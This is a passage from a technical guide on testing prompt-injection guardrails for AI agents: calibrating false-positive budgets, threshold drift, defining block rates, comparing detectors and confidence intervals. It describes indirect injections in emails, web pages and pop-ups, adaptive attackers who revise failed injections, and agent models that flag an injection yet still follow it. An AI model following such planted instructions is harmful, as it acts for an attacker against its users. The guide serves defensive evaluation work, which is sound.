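The quantile rule assumes that the scores are all different. Many detectors give their most suspicious items almost the same score, and rounding makes those scores identical. Suppose six of the 1,000 invented calibration tasks score 1.00 and the next nine score 0.99. The guardrail can then interrupt 0.6% or 1.5% of tasks, but no percentage in between. The tester should take the lower rate, because the higher one exceeds the budget, and then set the other guardrail's threshold to interrupt 0.6% as well.

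Sometimes benign items tie at the top of the scale. For two detectors from ProtectAI, Jacob and colleagues could meet a false-positive target of 0.05% only with a threshold of 1.0. The detectors flag nothing at that threshold, so the researchers recorded a detection rate of zero. Storing scores with more decimal places can separate some ties. For example, PromptGuard's threshold of 0.99988 would have been impossible with scores rounded to two places.

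Some products return only yes or no, so the tester can't change their false-positive rate. The tester instead matches the tunable guardrail to the fixed one. If the fixed product flags 23 of the 1,000 invented calibration tasks, the tester sets the other guardrail's threshold so that it also flags 23. Both then have a false-positive rate of about 2.3%. If the budget was 1%, the report should also state that the fixed product exceeded it, since a good block rate at 2.3% doesn't help a team that can accept only 1%.

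Two guardrails with fixed settings may have no false-positive rate in common. One is then clearly better only if it stops more attacks and interrupts fewer benign tasks. Otherwise, the tester can report each guardrail's block rate and false-positive rate, but must decide how many interruptions a stopped attack is worth before naming a winner.

A language model that judges text by answering yes or no doesn't necessarily have a fixed false-positive rate. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked a small open model whether an input contained an injection and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. Testers can set a threshold on this finely graded score, but only if they have access to the model's probabilities.

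### How many benign tasks a claim needs

Suppose that A and B each interrupt ten of the 1,000 invented benign test tasks, so both meet the 1% budget exactly. The exact 95% confidence interval for each rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so A's true rate could be well below 1% and B's well above it. This uncertainty also affects the block rates, because the guardrail with the higher true false-positive rate has the looser threshold.

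The counts are compatible with the budget, but they don't prove that either guardrail stays within it. A tester who wants to claim a rate of at most 1% has to show that higher rates are implausible. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent tasks would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A tester who sees no false alarms in 299 tasks can therefore claim a rate of at most 1% with 95% one-sided confidence. With one false alarm, the same claim requires 473 tasks.

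To claim a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 tasks without a false alarm. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives nearly the same upper limit. Public benchmarks are too small for such claims. In Liu's test, a detector from Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 97 benign tasks, which supports a rate of at most 3.0% per task.

The same arithmetic limits calibration. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the stricter threshold rule needs a minimum number of benign tasks. With fewer than 299, the team can still set a threshold, but even the safest one available under the rule, the highest calibration score, can't guarantee a 1% false-positive budget with 95% confidence.

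These numbers hold only if the tasks are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Benign tasks made from a few templates, like reworded attacks, provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks.

### Thresholds that miss their budget on new data

More calibration tasks reduce chance error, but not the error that comes from drawing them from the wrong source. Biswas tested this with three released detectors (ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2) and the language-model judge. For each, he set the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of the scores on 399 benign prompts, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%. He then applied the frozen threshold to documents from BIPIA's email and table tasks and to the NotInject sentences, which are prompts with suspicious words.

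| Share of benign items flagged | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 399 prompts used for calibration | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 778 emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 398 benign prompts from a jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| 339 prompts with suspicious words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

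The first row is 1% by construction. In the other rows, thresholds that were supposed to meet the same budget produced false-positive rates from 0.1% to 46%. The errors differ between detectors, so no single correction would fix them. On the jailbreak dataset's benign prompts, ProtectAI v2 slightly exceeded the budget, while the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged almost a fifth.

Such errors can reverse a comparison. With the frozen thresholds, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of 60 scam and misinformation injections in emails and tables, and the judge caught 53%. But Prompt Guard 2 also flagged 14.5% of the benign documents, while the judge flagged only 0.1%. When Biswas reset Prompt Guard 2's threshold to flag 1% of those same benign documents, it caught 32% of the injections, fewer than the judge had caught with a tenth of the false positives. Sixty attacks is a small sample, but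 a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Resetting the threshold can also show that a detector is poor at telling attacks from benign documents in the new data. ProtectAI v2 had caught 35% of the same injections while flagging 39.7% of the benign documents, which is worse than random flagging. To hold its false positives to 1%, Biswas had to raise the threshold to 1.0, and it then caught one of the 60 injections. Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that scores benign documents as high as attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) moved the thresholds of three other detectors through their whole range and similarly concluded that their false alarms on suspicious-looking benign text came from what the detectors had learned rather than from a badly chosen threshold.

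The judge had the opposite problem, with a false-positive rate only a tenth of the budget. It missed 80.5% of the 150 injections that tried to change the form of the model's answer, for example by having it reply in code. Its AUC on these attacks was 0.91, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more of them within the budget. A false-positive rate far below the budget is therefore also a calibration error, and it puts the guardrail at a disadvantage in a comparison.

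Tehabsim and colleagues found the same drift in detectors that identify jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. They calibrated a detector called MTK to a 5% budget on 200 curated prompts. It then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model it was monitoring. With only 200 calibration prompts, the researchers expected chance to raise the rate to at most about 9%. Calibrating on 200 real prompts instead lowered the false-positive rates, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

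With thresholds set on real users' prompts, MTK stayed close to the 5% budget, but its average detection rate on one model fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Its detection rate for a single type of attack could also depend on tiny changes in the threshold. On the same model, it caught 11.4% of one type at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Testers comparing two guardrails should therefore also report block rates at slightly higher and lower thresholds, to show whether a small calibration error would change the result.

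The calibration tasks for A and B should come from the agent's own benign work. The team should remeasure the false-positive rate whenever it adds a tool, because a new tool can change the text that A scans and the actions that B checks.

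## Measuring block rates on indirect injections

Once both thresholds are frozen, the tester can run the guardrails on the attack episodes and count how many attacks each one stops. But testers disagree about what counts as a stopped attack. Some attacks would fail even without a guardrail, because the agent's model ignores them.

### Four ways to count a stopped attack

In the invented test of 100 attack episodes, the guardrail stopped 60 attacks in time. Suppose the agent also finished the user's task in 45 of those 60 episodes. The test then gives four figures that a vendor could call a block rate.

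| What the tester counts | Invented result | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail flagged the injection | 70% | The guardrail's log |
| The guardrail stopped the harmful action | 60% | The order of flags and tool calls |
| The attacker did not reach the goal | 78% | The state of the environment afterwards |
| The guardrail stopped the attack and the agent finished the user's task | 45% | All of the above, plus a check of the user's task |

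Only the 60% is a block rate in the strict sense. The 45% also matters to users, and that kind of rate can be far lower than the block rate when a guardrail discards whole emails or documents. Help Net Security reports such a case from He and colleagues, who compared the detector PromptGuard with PIPETTE, their method of training an agent to check each action against the user's request. Under one attack on the small model Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE. But the agent protected by PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, compared with 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE.

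*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) uses a joint score that requires the attack to fail and the agent to complete the user's task. An agent that refuses everything therefore scores zero. The score also includes attacks that the model ignored, so it measures the agent and the guardrail together.

Testers have to decide in advance how to count attacks that only partly succeed. Dingeto and Leeney use a language model as the judge, which gives a separate verdict when an attack changes what the agent does but misses part of its goal. They include these cases in the attack success rate. Testers also have to decide which scenarios belong in the denominator. In the same study, the program that writes the attacks failed to produce a valid injection for up to 14 of the 215 scenarios per model. The paper excludes these cases in one passage and counts them as failed attacks in another, a difference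 that could change a success rate by several percentage points.

### Crediting the guardrail or the model

To separate the guardrail's contribution from the model's, the tester runs the same attacks on the same agent without the guardrail. If a share S₀ of the attacks succeeds without it and a share S₁ succeeds with it, the guardrail prevents

(S₀ − S₁) / S₀

of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

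Anthropic published figures that allow this calculation for its browser agent. An adaptive attacker, with 100 attempts per environment, succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. The older safeguards therefore prevented about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the improved safeguards about 83%. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the 5% reduction could be due to chance. Without the 8.0% baseline, a reader might credit the older safeguards with stopping 92.4% of attacks, although the model resisted 92.0% without them.

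The choice of agent also limits how much a guardrail can reduce attack success. Without a guardrail, Dingeto and Leeney's attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32% of scenarios and against Gemini 3 Flash in 81%, so a perfect guardrail would lower attack success by those amounts in percentage points. Their guardrail, AgentRedGuard, lowered it by 75 to 77 points on three vulnerable models. This is a large effect, but the researchers work for StackOne, which built both the guardrail and the test, and they trained the guardrail on runs from the same benchmark. They report that the gain carried over to four connected services and to attacks written by two other model families, all of which they held out from training. They also selected the scenarios using Claude Haiku, so the success rates are higher than they would be for unselected attacks.

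Testing a guardrail only on attacks that succeeded without it can make a useless guardrail look effective, because an agent may behave differently each time it runs. Suppose each of 100 attacks succeeds half the time, with or without the guardrail. About 50 will succeed in the run without it. If the tester repeats only those 50 with the guardrail, about 25 will fail by chance, and the guardrail will seem to have stopped half of them. Running all 100 attacks in both conditions avoids this error, since about 50 succeed each time and the calculated effect is close to zero. Repeating each attack several times also shows which ones succeed reliably.

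Another solution is to let the guardrail record its verdicts without blocking. The tester can then see, within a single run, whether an attack succeeded and whether the guardrail flagged it early enough to prevent the harm. This removes random differences between runs, but it can't show what the agent would have done after a block, such as trying another route or giving up on the user's task. The tester therefore still needs runs in which the guardrail blocks.

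Few attacks succeed against a strong model, which leaves little data for measuring a guardrail. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). At that rate, a tester would need about 25,000 attacks to get 50 successes. Testing the guardrail on a weaker agent takes fewer attacks, but those that succeed against a weak model may be easier to detect than those that succeed against a strong one. The report should therefore name the agent's model and give both the block rate on all attacks and the share of otherwise successful attacks that the guardrail prevented.

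### Models that flag an injection and still follow it

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can recognise an injection in a web page also resist it when acting as agents. Its benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and the pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites that a deployed browser agent had read. The researchers first asked each model to classify a page, then separately gave fifteen of the models a user's task to carry out on the attacked page. Another language model judged whether they followed the injection.

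Across the fifteen models, 74.15% of the injections a model followed were ones it had flagged in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, while GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97%. A model's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent. The model may still work well as a guardrail if it runs as a separate check whose verdict stops the agent, but a team doesn't get that protection by relying on the agent to notice attacks itself.

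The tester's definition of success also has a large effect on the results. In a further experiment on 1,024 tasks, Chen and colleagues fixed the attacker's goal in advance and checked whether the agent's answer or the state of the environment met it. The original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 2.05% of tasks. The tasks and set-up differed from the earlier test, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But part of the gap is probably because an agent can follow an injection without achieving what the attacker wants.

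The classification results also show why a single accuracy score cannot replace a false-positive budget. Chen and colleagues rank the models by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks. On pages in HTML format, GPT-6 Astra has an F1 of 91.55 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 86.50. The figures imply that Astra caught about 97% of the injections and Opus 5.5 about 80%, but Astra also flagged 14.32% of the benign pages, compared with 4.03% for Opus 5.5. Half of the test pages contain attacks, so false positives count for much less in F1 than they would in ordinary browsing, where attacks are rare. At this setting, Astra would exceed a false-positive budget of 5% per page.

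The false-positive rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between a quarter and a third of the pages. On HTML pages, its false-positive rate was 6.53% among those it answered and 23.57% when every refusal was counted as a flag. Whether to count refusals as flags depends on what the deployment does when the guardrail gives no verdict. If the agent stops, a refusal on a benign page is a false positive.

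Two features of the benchmark probably raise the detection rates. The researchers kept an injection only if it received at least four of six votes from three models, including GPT-5.5, so the benchmark mostly lacks attacks that these models overlook. The researchers, several of whom work at Perplexity, also trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on other benchmark pages built in the same way as the test pages. It had the highest F1, 98.29 on HTML, and flagged only 1.35% of benign HTML pages.

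### Fifteen detectors at a 1% false-positive rate

Liu compared fifteen detectors and two language-model judges at the same 1% false-positive rate on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA, a comparison that F1 cannot provide. The test replays tool calls without a live agent, so it measures detection rather than blocking. The detection rate should be close to the block rate in a deployment that removes each flagged output before the agent reads it. The false-positive figures in the first two columns of results come from each detector's default threshold, and the detection figures come from the 1% setting.

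| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | Benign AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
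| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
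| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard, whose training data included complete BIPIA inputs, caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections and 2.1% of AgentDojo's. Horizon-Labs had the highest block rate on both agent benchmarks but caught only 37.7% of BIPIA's injections. Prismor and Sheltron exchanged ranks between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

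Liu compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, a statistic unrelated to the benchmark of similar name. It is the share of detector pairs that are in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share that are in opposite order. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For detection on BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ is 0.01. Of the 105 pairs among the fifteen detectors, 53 are in the same order on both benchmarks and 52 are in opposite order, so a detector's rank on BIPIA gives essentially no information about its rank on AgentDojo. Between the two agent benchmarks, τ is 0.28, which could be due to chance with so few detectors.

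Detectors' false-positive rankings carry over between benchmarks better than their detection rankings do, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of τ-bench's benign outputs and 30.1% of AgentDojo's, which would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks. But it flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. A team can therefore use a public agent benchmark to rule out detectors that interrupt too much work, but it should measure detection on its own agent's tool outputs.

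The format of the outputs explains some of the false positives. AgentDojo returns records with field names. Removing those names lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold from 20.0% to 6.7% on the mixed set of benign and injected outputs, and barely changed detection. But at the 1% setting, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injections.

The detection rates are less certain than the table suggests. Liu set each 1% threshold on the test's own benign outputs. On AgentDojo, 1% of the 585 benign outputs is about five, and each output appears three times, so the threshold depends on the scores of only one or two distinct outputs. The effect is clearest for the Llama-based judge, which gave a few benign outputs high scores. It caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo injections, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

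Small differences near the top of the table, such as 73.8% for Wolf Defender and 72.2% for Prismor, therefore don't establish a ranking. Liu also tried five other attack templates, and the top four detectors kept their order. This is some evidence that their order doesn't depend on the choice of attack template, but the thresholds still came from the same benign outputs. This problem can't explain the much larger gaps, such as PIGuard's between BIPIA and AgentDojo.

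The judges received the user's request along with each tool output, which should help them detect instructions that don't belong. They still caught fewer injections than the best detectors on both agent benchmarks. Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0% when Liu also gave it the user's request, a use its developers do not document.

An overall detection rate can also hide a type of attack that a method mostly misses. Some BIPIA injections are instructions to perform a harmless task unrelated to the user's. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%. The Qwen-based judge caught more than 60% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the model answered the user's question. Liu had prompted the judge to look for unwanted actions or tasks, so it might have done better with a different prompt.

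*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), the Mozilla.ai comparison that favoured PIGuard, reports that PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in BIPIA's emails and that 79% of the items it flagged were attacks. The test had almost equal numbers of attacks and benign items, so PIGuard must have flagged about a quarter of the benign ones, far above a 1% false-positive budget. The benign items also came from a collection of ordinary prompts rather than from BIPIA's emails and tables, so a detector could have raised its score by telling documents apart from prompts.

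### Injections without an explicit instruction

All the attacks that Liu inserted into the agent benchmarks were explicit instructions, but 390 of the 991 malicious texts in WAInjectBench, the benchmark for web agents, contain no explicit instruction. The best single text detector that Liu and colleagues tested was PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. It caught about 46% of the malicious texts with an explicit instruction and none of the others, which is about 28% overall.

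Even the 46% depends on the mix of attacks. PromptArmor caught 96% of one group of instructions in web text and 61% of those in comments and issue reports, but only two of 216 instructions in pop-ups, where extra text obscured them. The same detector would have scored much higher on a test set with fewer pop-ups. The tester should therefore report the block rate and the number of attacks for each type of attack.

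Whether a guardrail reads a page as text or as a screenshot also affects what it can catch. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o screenshots instead of text, it flagged 75% of the pages with malicious pop-ups. They also rewrote the attacks placed in comments by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping the intent, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The 70% is higher than the 61% in the main results, so PromptArmor's exact detection rate on these attacks is unclear, but the fall is large.

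Combining the five text detectors raised detection only slightly. Flagging a text whenever any of them flagged it caught about 31% of the attacks, three percentage points more than PromptArmor alone, but the false-positive rate was 1.7%, against 0.1% for PromptArmor. On comments and issue reports, the combined false-positive rate was 2.48% per text, which Liu and colleagues estimate would become about 15.5% per page, since a page has almost seven such texts on average. The extra detections may not justify the extra false positives, and a fair comparison would first set the combination to the same false-positive budget as PromptArmor.

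### A comparison by a vendor

In April 2026, the maker of DKnownAI Guard published a comparison of its product with three competitors. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report that DKnownAI Guard had the highest recall (detection rate), 96.5%, and the highest true-negative rate (the share of benign items let through), 90.4%. It therefore blocked 9.6% of benign items.

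| Product | Harmful items blocked, of 852 | Benign items blocked, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

Each product ran at its own setting, so the false-positive rates differ. Lakera Guard blocked more harmful items than the AWS product but also more benign ones, and the test can't show which would do better at the same false-positive rate. DKnownAI Guard blocked the most harmful items and the fewest benign ones, so a looser threshold doesn't explain its lead. But it blocked only ten more harmful items than Lakera Guard and one fewer benign item than the AWS product. All four products had false-positive rates far above 1% on these items, and their ranking at 1% could be different.

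The researchers also set different thresholds for what counted as a block: any severity above zero for Azure's content filter, but only a high-confidence result for Lakera Guard. Azure's high false-positive rate may partly reflect this choice.

All 1,018 items came from datasets of attacks and harmful requests. The vendor's team reviewed them and relabelled 166 as benign. These borderline items are harder to classify than ordinary tool outputs, as Li and colleagues point out, so the false-positive rates would probably be lower in normal use. The team labelled the items before running the products, so the results could not influence the labels. But the same company decided what counted as a threat for both its product and the test, and an independent team might have labelled some items differently.

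The 96.5% also isn't a detection rate for indirect injections, because the datasets include jailbreaks and toxic questions, and an item counted as blocked if either the attack detector or the harmful-content filter flagged it. The report gives no separate result for instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. To use the figure, a buyer would need the results for those items alone, at equal false-positive rates, on tool outputs the vendor did not select.

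### One attempt and many

An attacker can send ten emails to the same mailbox. If a guardrail stops each attempt with probability b, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts gets through with probability

1 − bᵏ.

If a guardrail blocks 95% of injections and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For 100 attempts, it is more than 99%.

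Real attempts are not independent. Suppose a guardrail fails on every attempt in 5% of tasks and never fails in the others. Its block rate is also 95%, but after ten or 100 attempts the attacker still gets through in only 5% of tasks. Measurements on Anthropic's models suggest that most real systems fall between this extreme and full independence. The last column shows the success rate expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the measured rate for one attempt.

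| Model and test | Success after one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
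| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security. In every row, the attacker succeeded less often than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest after many attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, and further attempts on the hard ones succeed less often.

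An attacker who learns from failures can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised each injection after studying why it had failed. The original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 0.49% of tasks, which would give about 27% after 64 independent attempts. The revised injections succeeded in 65.23%. Against Sonnet 5, the same method reached 30.66%, below the 73% that the formula predicts. Because the formula can give a rate that is too low or too high, the tester has to measure repeated attempts directly.

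It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from learning rather than from more tries. Dingeto and Leeney found that retries raised attack success by 13.6 percentage points over a single injection. Feedback added another 8.3 points, but with only 96 cases the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 21, so the study doesn't show that feedback helped.

Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal. The revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when the goal was to change the agent's answer, but 7.90% of the time when it was to change the environment, such as by altering a file. For a team mainly worried about unauthorised actions, the overall figure of 30.66% overstates the risk.

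A safeguard's measured benefit also depends on the number of attempts. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a relative reduction of about 27%. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered an adaptive attacker's success rate on single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, a relative reduction of about 70%. The models and environments differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of attempts, but quoting either reduction without that number would be misleading.

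The environment can matter more than the safeguards. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards, while a single attempt in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and the model has improved on these tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and the Gray Swan result of 2.0% within 15 attempts shows that attacks can still succeed elsewhere.

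A tester can estimate the effect of repeated attempts from a fixed test set if each task has several injections. Suppose a task has n injections and c of them get past the guardrail. An attacker who picks k at random, without learning, gets at least one through with probability

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of five injections get past the guardrail, an attacker who tries two of the five succeeds 70% of the time. Averaging this probability over all tasks accounts for the fact that some are easier to attack than others.

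The tester runs guardrails A and B on 60 invented tasks with five injections each, and can report both the share of the 300 attacks that each guardrail stops and the share of tasks in which it stops all five. Two guardrails with the same block rate may differ in the second figure, because one's failures are in a few tasks and the other's are spread across many. The first protects more tasks against a persistent attacker, and the team may be able to fix the few tasks where it fails by restricting the tools they use.

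The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on what happens after the guardrail flags one. If the guardrail silently drops a poisoned email, the attacker can send another. If the first flag makes the team block the sender and inspect the mailbox, the attacker may get only one or two attempts from that address. When a model just ignores an injection, the team gets no such warning.

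## Confidence intervals for block rates and their differences

In the invented comparison, guardrail A stops 240 of the 300 attack episodes, a block rate of 80%, and guardrail B stops 255, or 85%. Another sample of tasks and injections would have given different counts, so the tester needs an interval for each rate and another for the five-point difference. The simple formulas for these intervals assume that the episodes are independent. These 300 episodes aren't, because they come from only 60 tasks, and correcting for this changes whether the test shows that B is better.

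### Three intervals for one rate

The textbook normal interval starts from the observed rate p̂ in n episodes and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For A, this gives 75.5% to 84.5%. The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where a good guardrail's results should lie. It estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so if a guardrail stops every attack, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even if the test had only ten attacks. If a guardrail's true block rate is 99% and a tester uses 100 attacks, the guardrail stops all 100 in about 37% of such tests. In those tests the interval excludes the true rate, so a 95% interval from this formula contains it only about 63% of the time.

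The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, a paper about their company's control layer for coding agents, give the formula, which is equivalent to

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For A, it gives 75.1% to 84.1%.

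The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit for A is the true block rate at which a guardrail would have a 2.5% chance of stopping 240 or more attacks, and its upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of stopping 240 or fewer.

| Invented result | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 of 300 stopped | 75.5% to 84.5% | 75.1% to 84.1% | 75.0% to 84.4% |
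| 297 of 300 stopped | 97.9% to 100.1% | 97.1% to 99.7% | 97.1% to 99.8% |
| 300 of 300 stopped | 100% to 100% | 98.7% to 100% | 98.8% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 stopped | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |

If the episodes are independent, the Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It is usually a little wider than the Wilson interval, whose coverage averages close to 95% but can fall below it for some true rates. The Clopper-Pearson interval therefore suits a claim that others will rely on, such as a minimum block rate in a contract, and the Wilson interval suits ordinary reports, although the two differ little with 300 attacks.

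An interval applies only to the kind of attack that the tester sampled. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail of the same name, which checks each tool call against what the user has authorised. The researchers attacked 30 AgentDojo cases with a program that revised its injections for up to 50 episodes per case. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 11.4% for the attack success rate against PACE. But the researchers drew the 30 cases from the 375, out of AgentDojo's 629, in which the attacker's calls exceeded the user's authority. PACE is designed to detect such calls, and the interval does not apply to the other 254 cases.

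### Five injections in one task

All three formulas treat A's 300 episodes as separate pieces of evidence, but a guardrail that stops one injection in a task is more likely to stop the other four. The within-task correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 when the outcomes of two injections in the same task are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. With m episodes per task, the variance of the block rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

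1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five injections per task and an invented correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 2.6. The 300 episodes then carry as much information as about 115 independent ones. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 71.8% to 86.3% with n = 115, compared with 75.1% to 84.1% with n = 300.

The tester can also correct for clustering without estimating ρ, by calculating A's block rate in each task and treating the 60 rates as the observations. With a correlation of 0.4, these rates would have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Dividing by √60 gives a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 2.3 from the formula for independent episodes.

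A test with few tasks can contain much less information than its number of episodes suggests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared prompt-based defences with fixed rules outside the model, using 156 attack episodes across 13 tasks for each combination of defence and real model. If the episodes were divided evenly, each task had 12, and a correlation of 0.4 between outcomes on the same task would make the 156 episodes about as informative as 29 independent ones.

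Episodes of the same task seem to have been even more correlated in the simulations of the strongest attackers. The attack success rates of 84.6%, 30.8% and 23.1% equal 11/13, 4/13 and 3/13, as they would if every episode of a task ended the same way. In that case the effective sample size is 13 tasks, and running more episodes of those tasks would add no information. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 of 13 runs from 13% to 58%.

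Episodes can also share an attack technique. If all 60 of the invented tasks use the same five techniques, an interval based on the tasks shows how A might perform on new tasks attacked in those five ways, but not how it would handle a sixth technique. Five techniques are too few to estimate well how the block rate varies between techniques, so the tester should give the rate for each one.

### The cluster bootstrap

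The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test results and checking how much the answer changes. To respect the clustering, the tester draws whole tasks:

1. Draw 60 tasks at random from the 60 in the test, with replacement. Some tasks will appear more than once, and about 22 will not appear at all.
2. For each task drawn, keep all five episodes and the results of both guardrails.
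3. Calculate both block rates and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 2,000 results are the limits of the 95% interval.

The method doesn't require an estimate of ρ, and it works for many statistics that have no convenient formula. However, its intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a dozen or so tasks.

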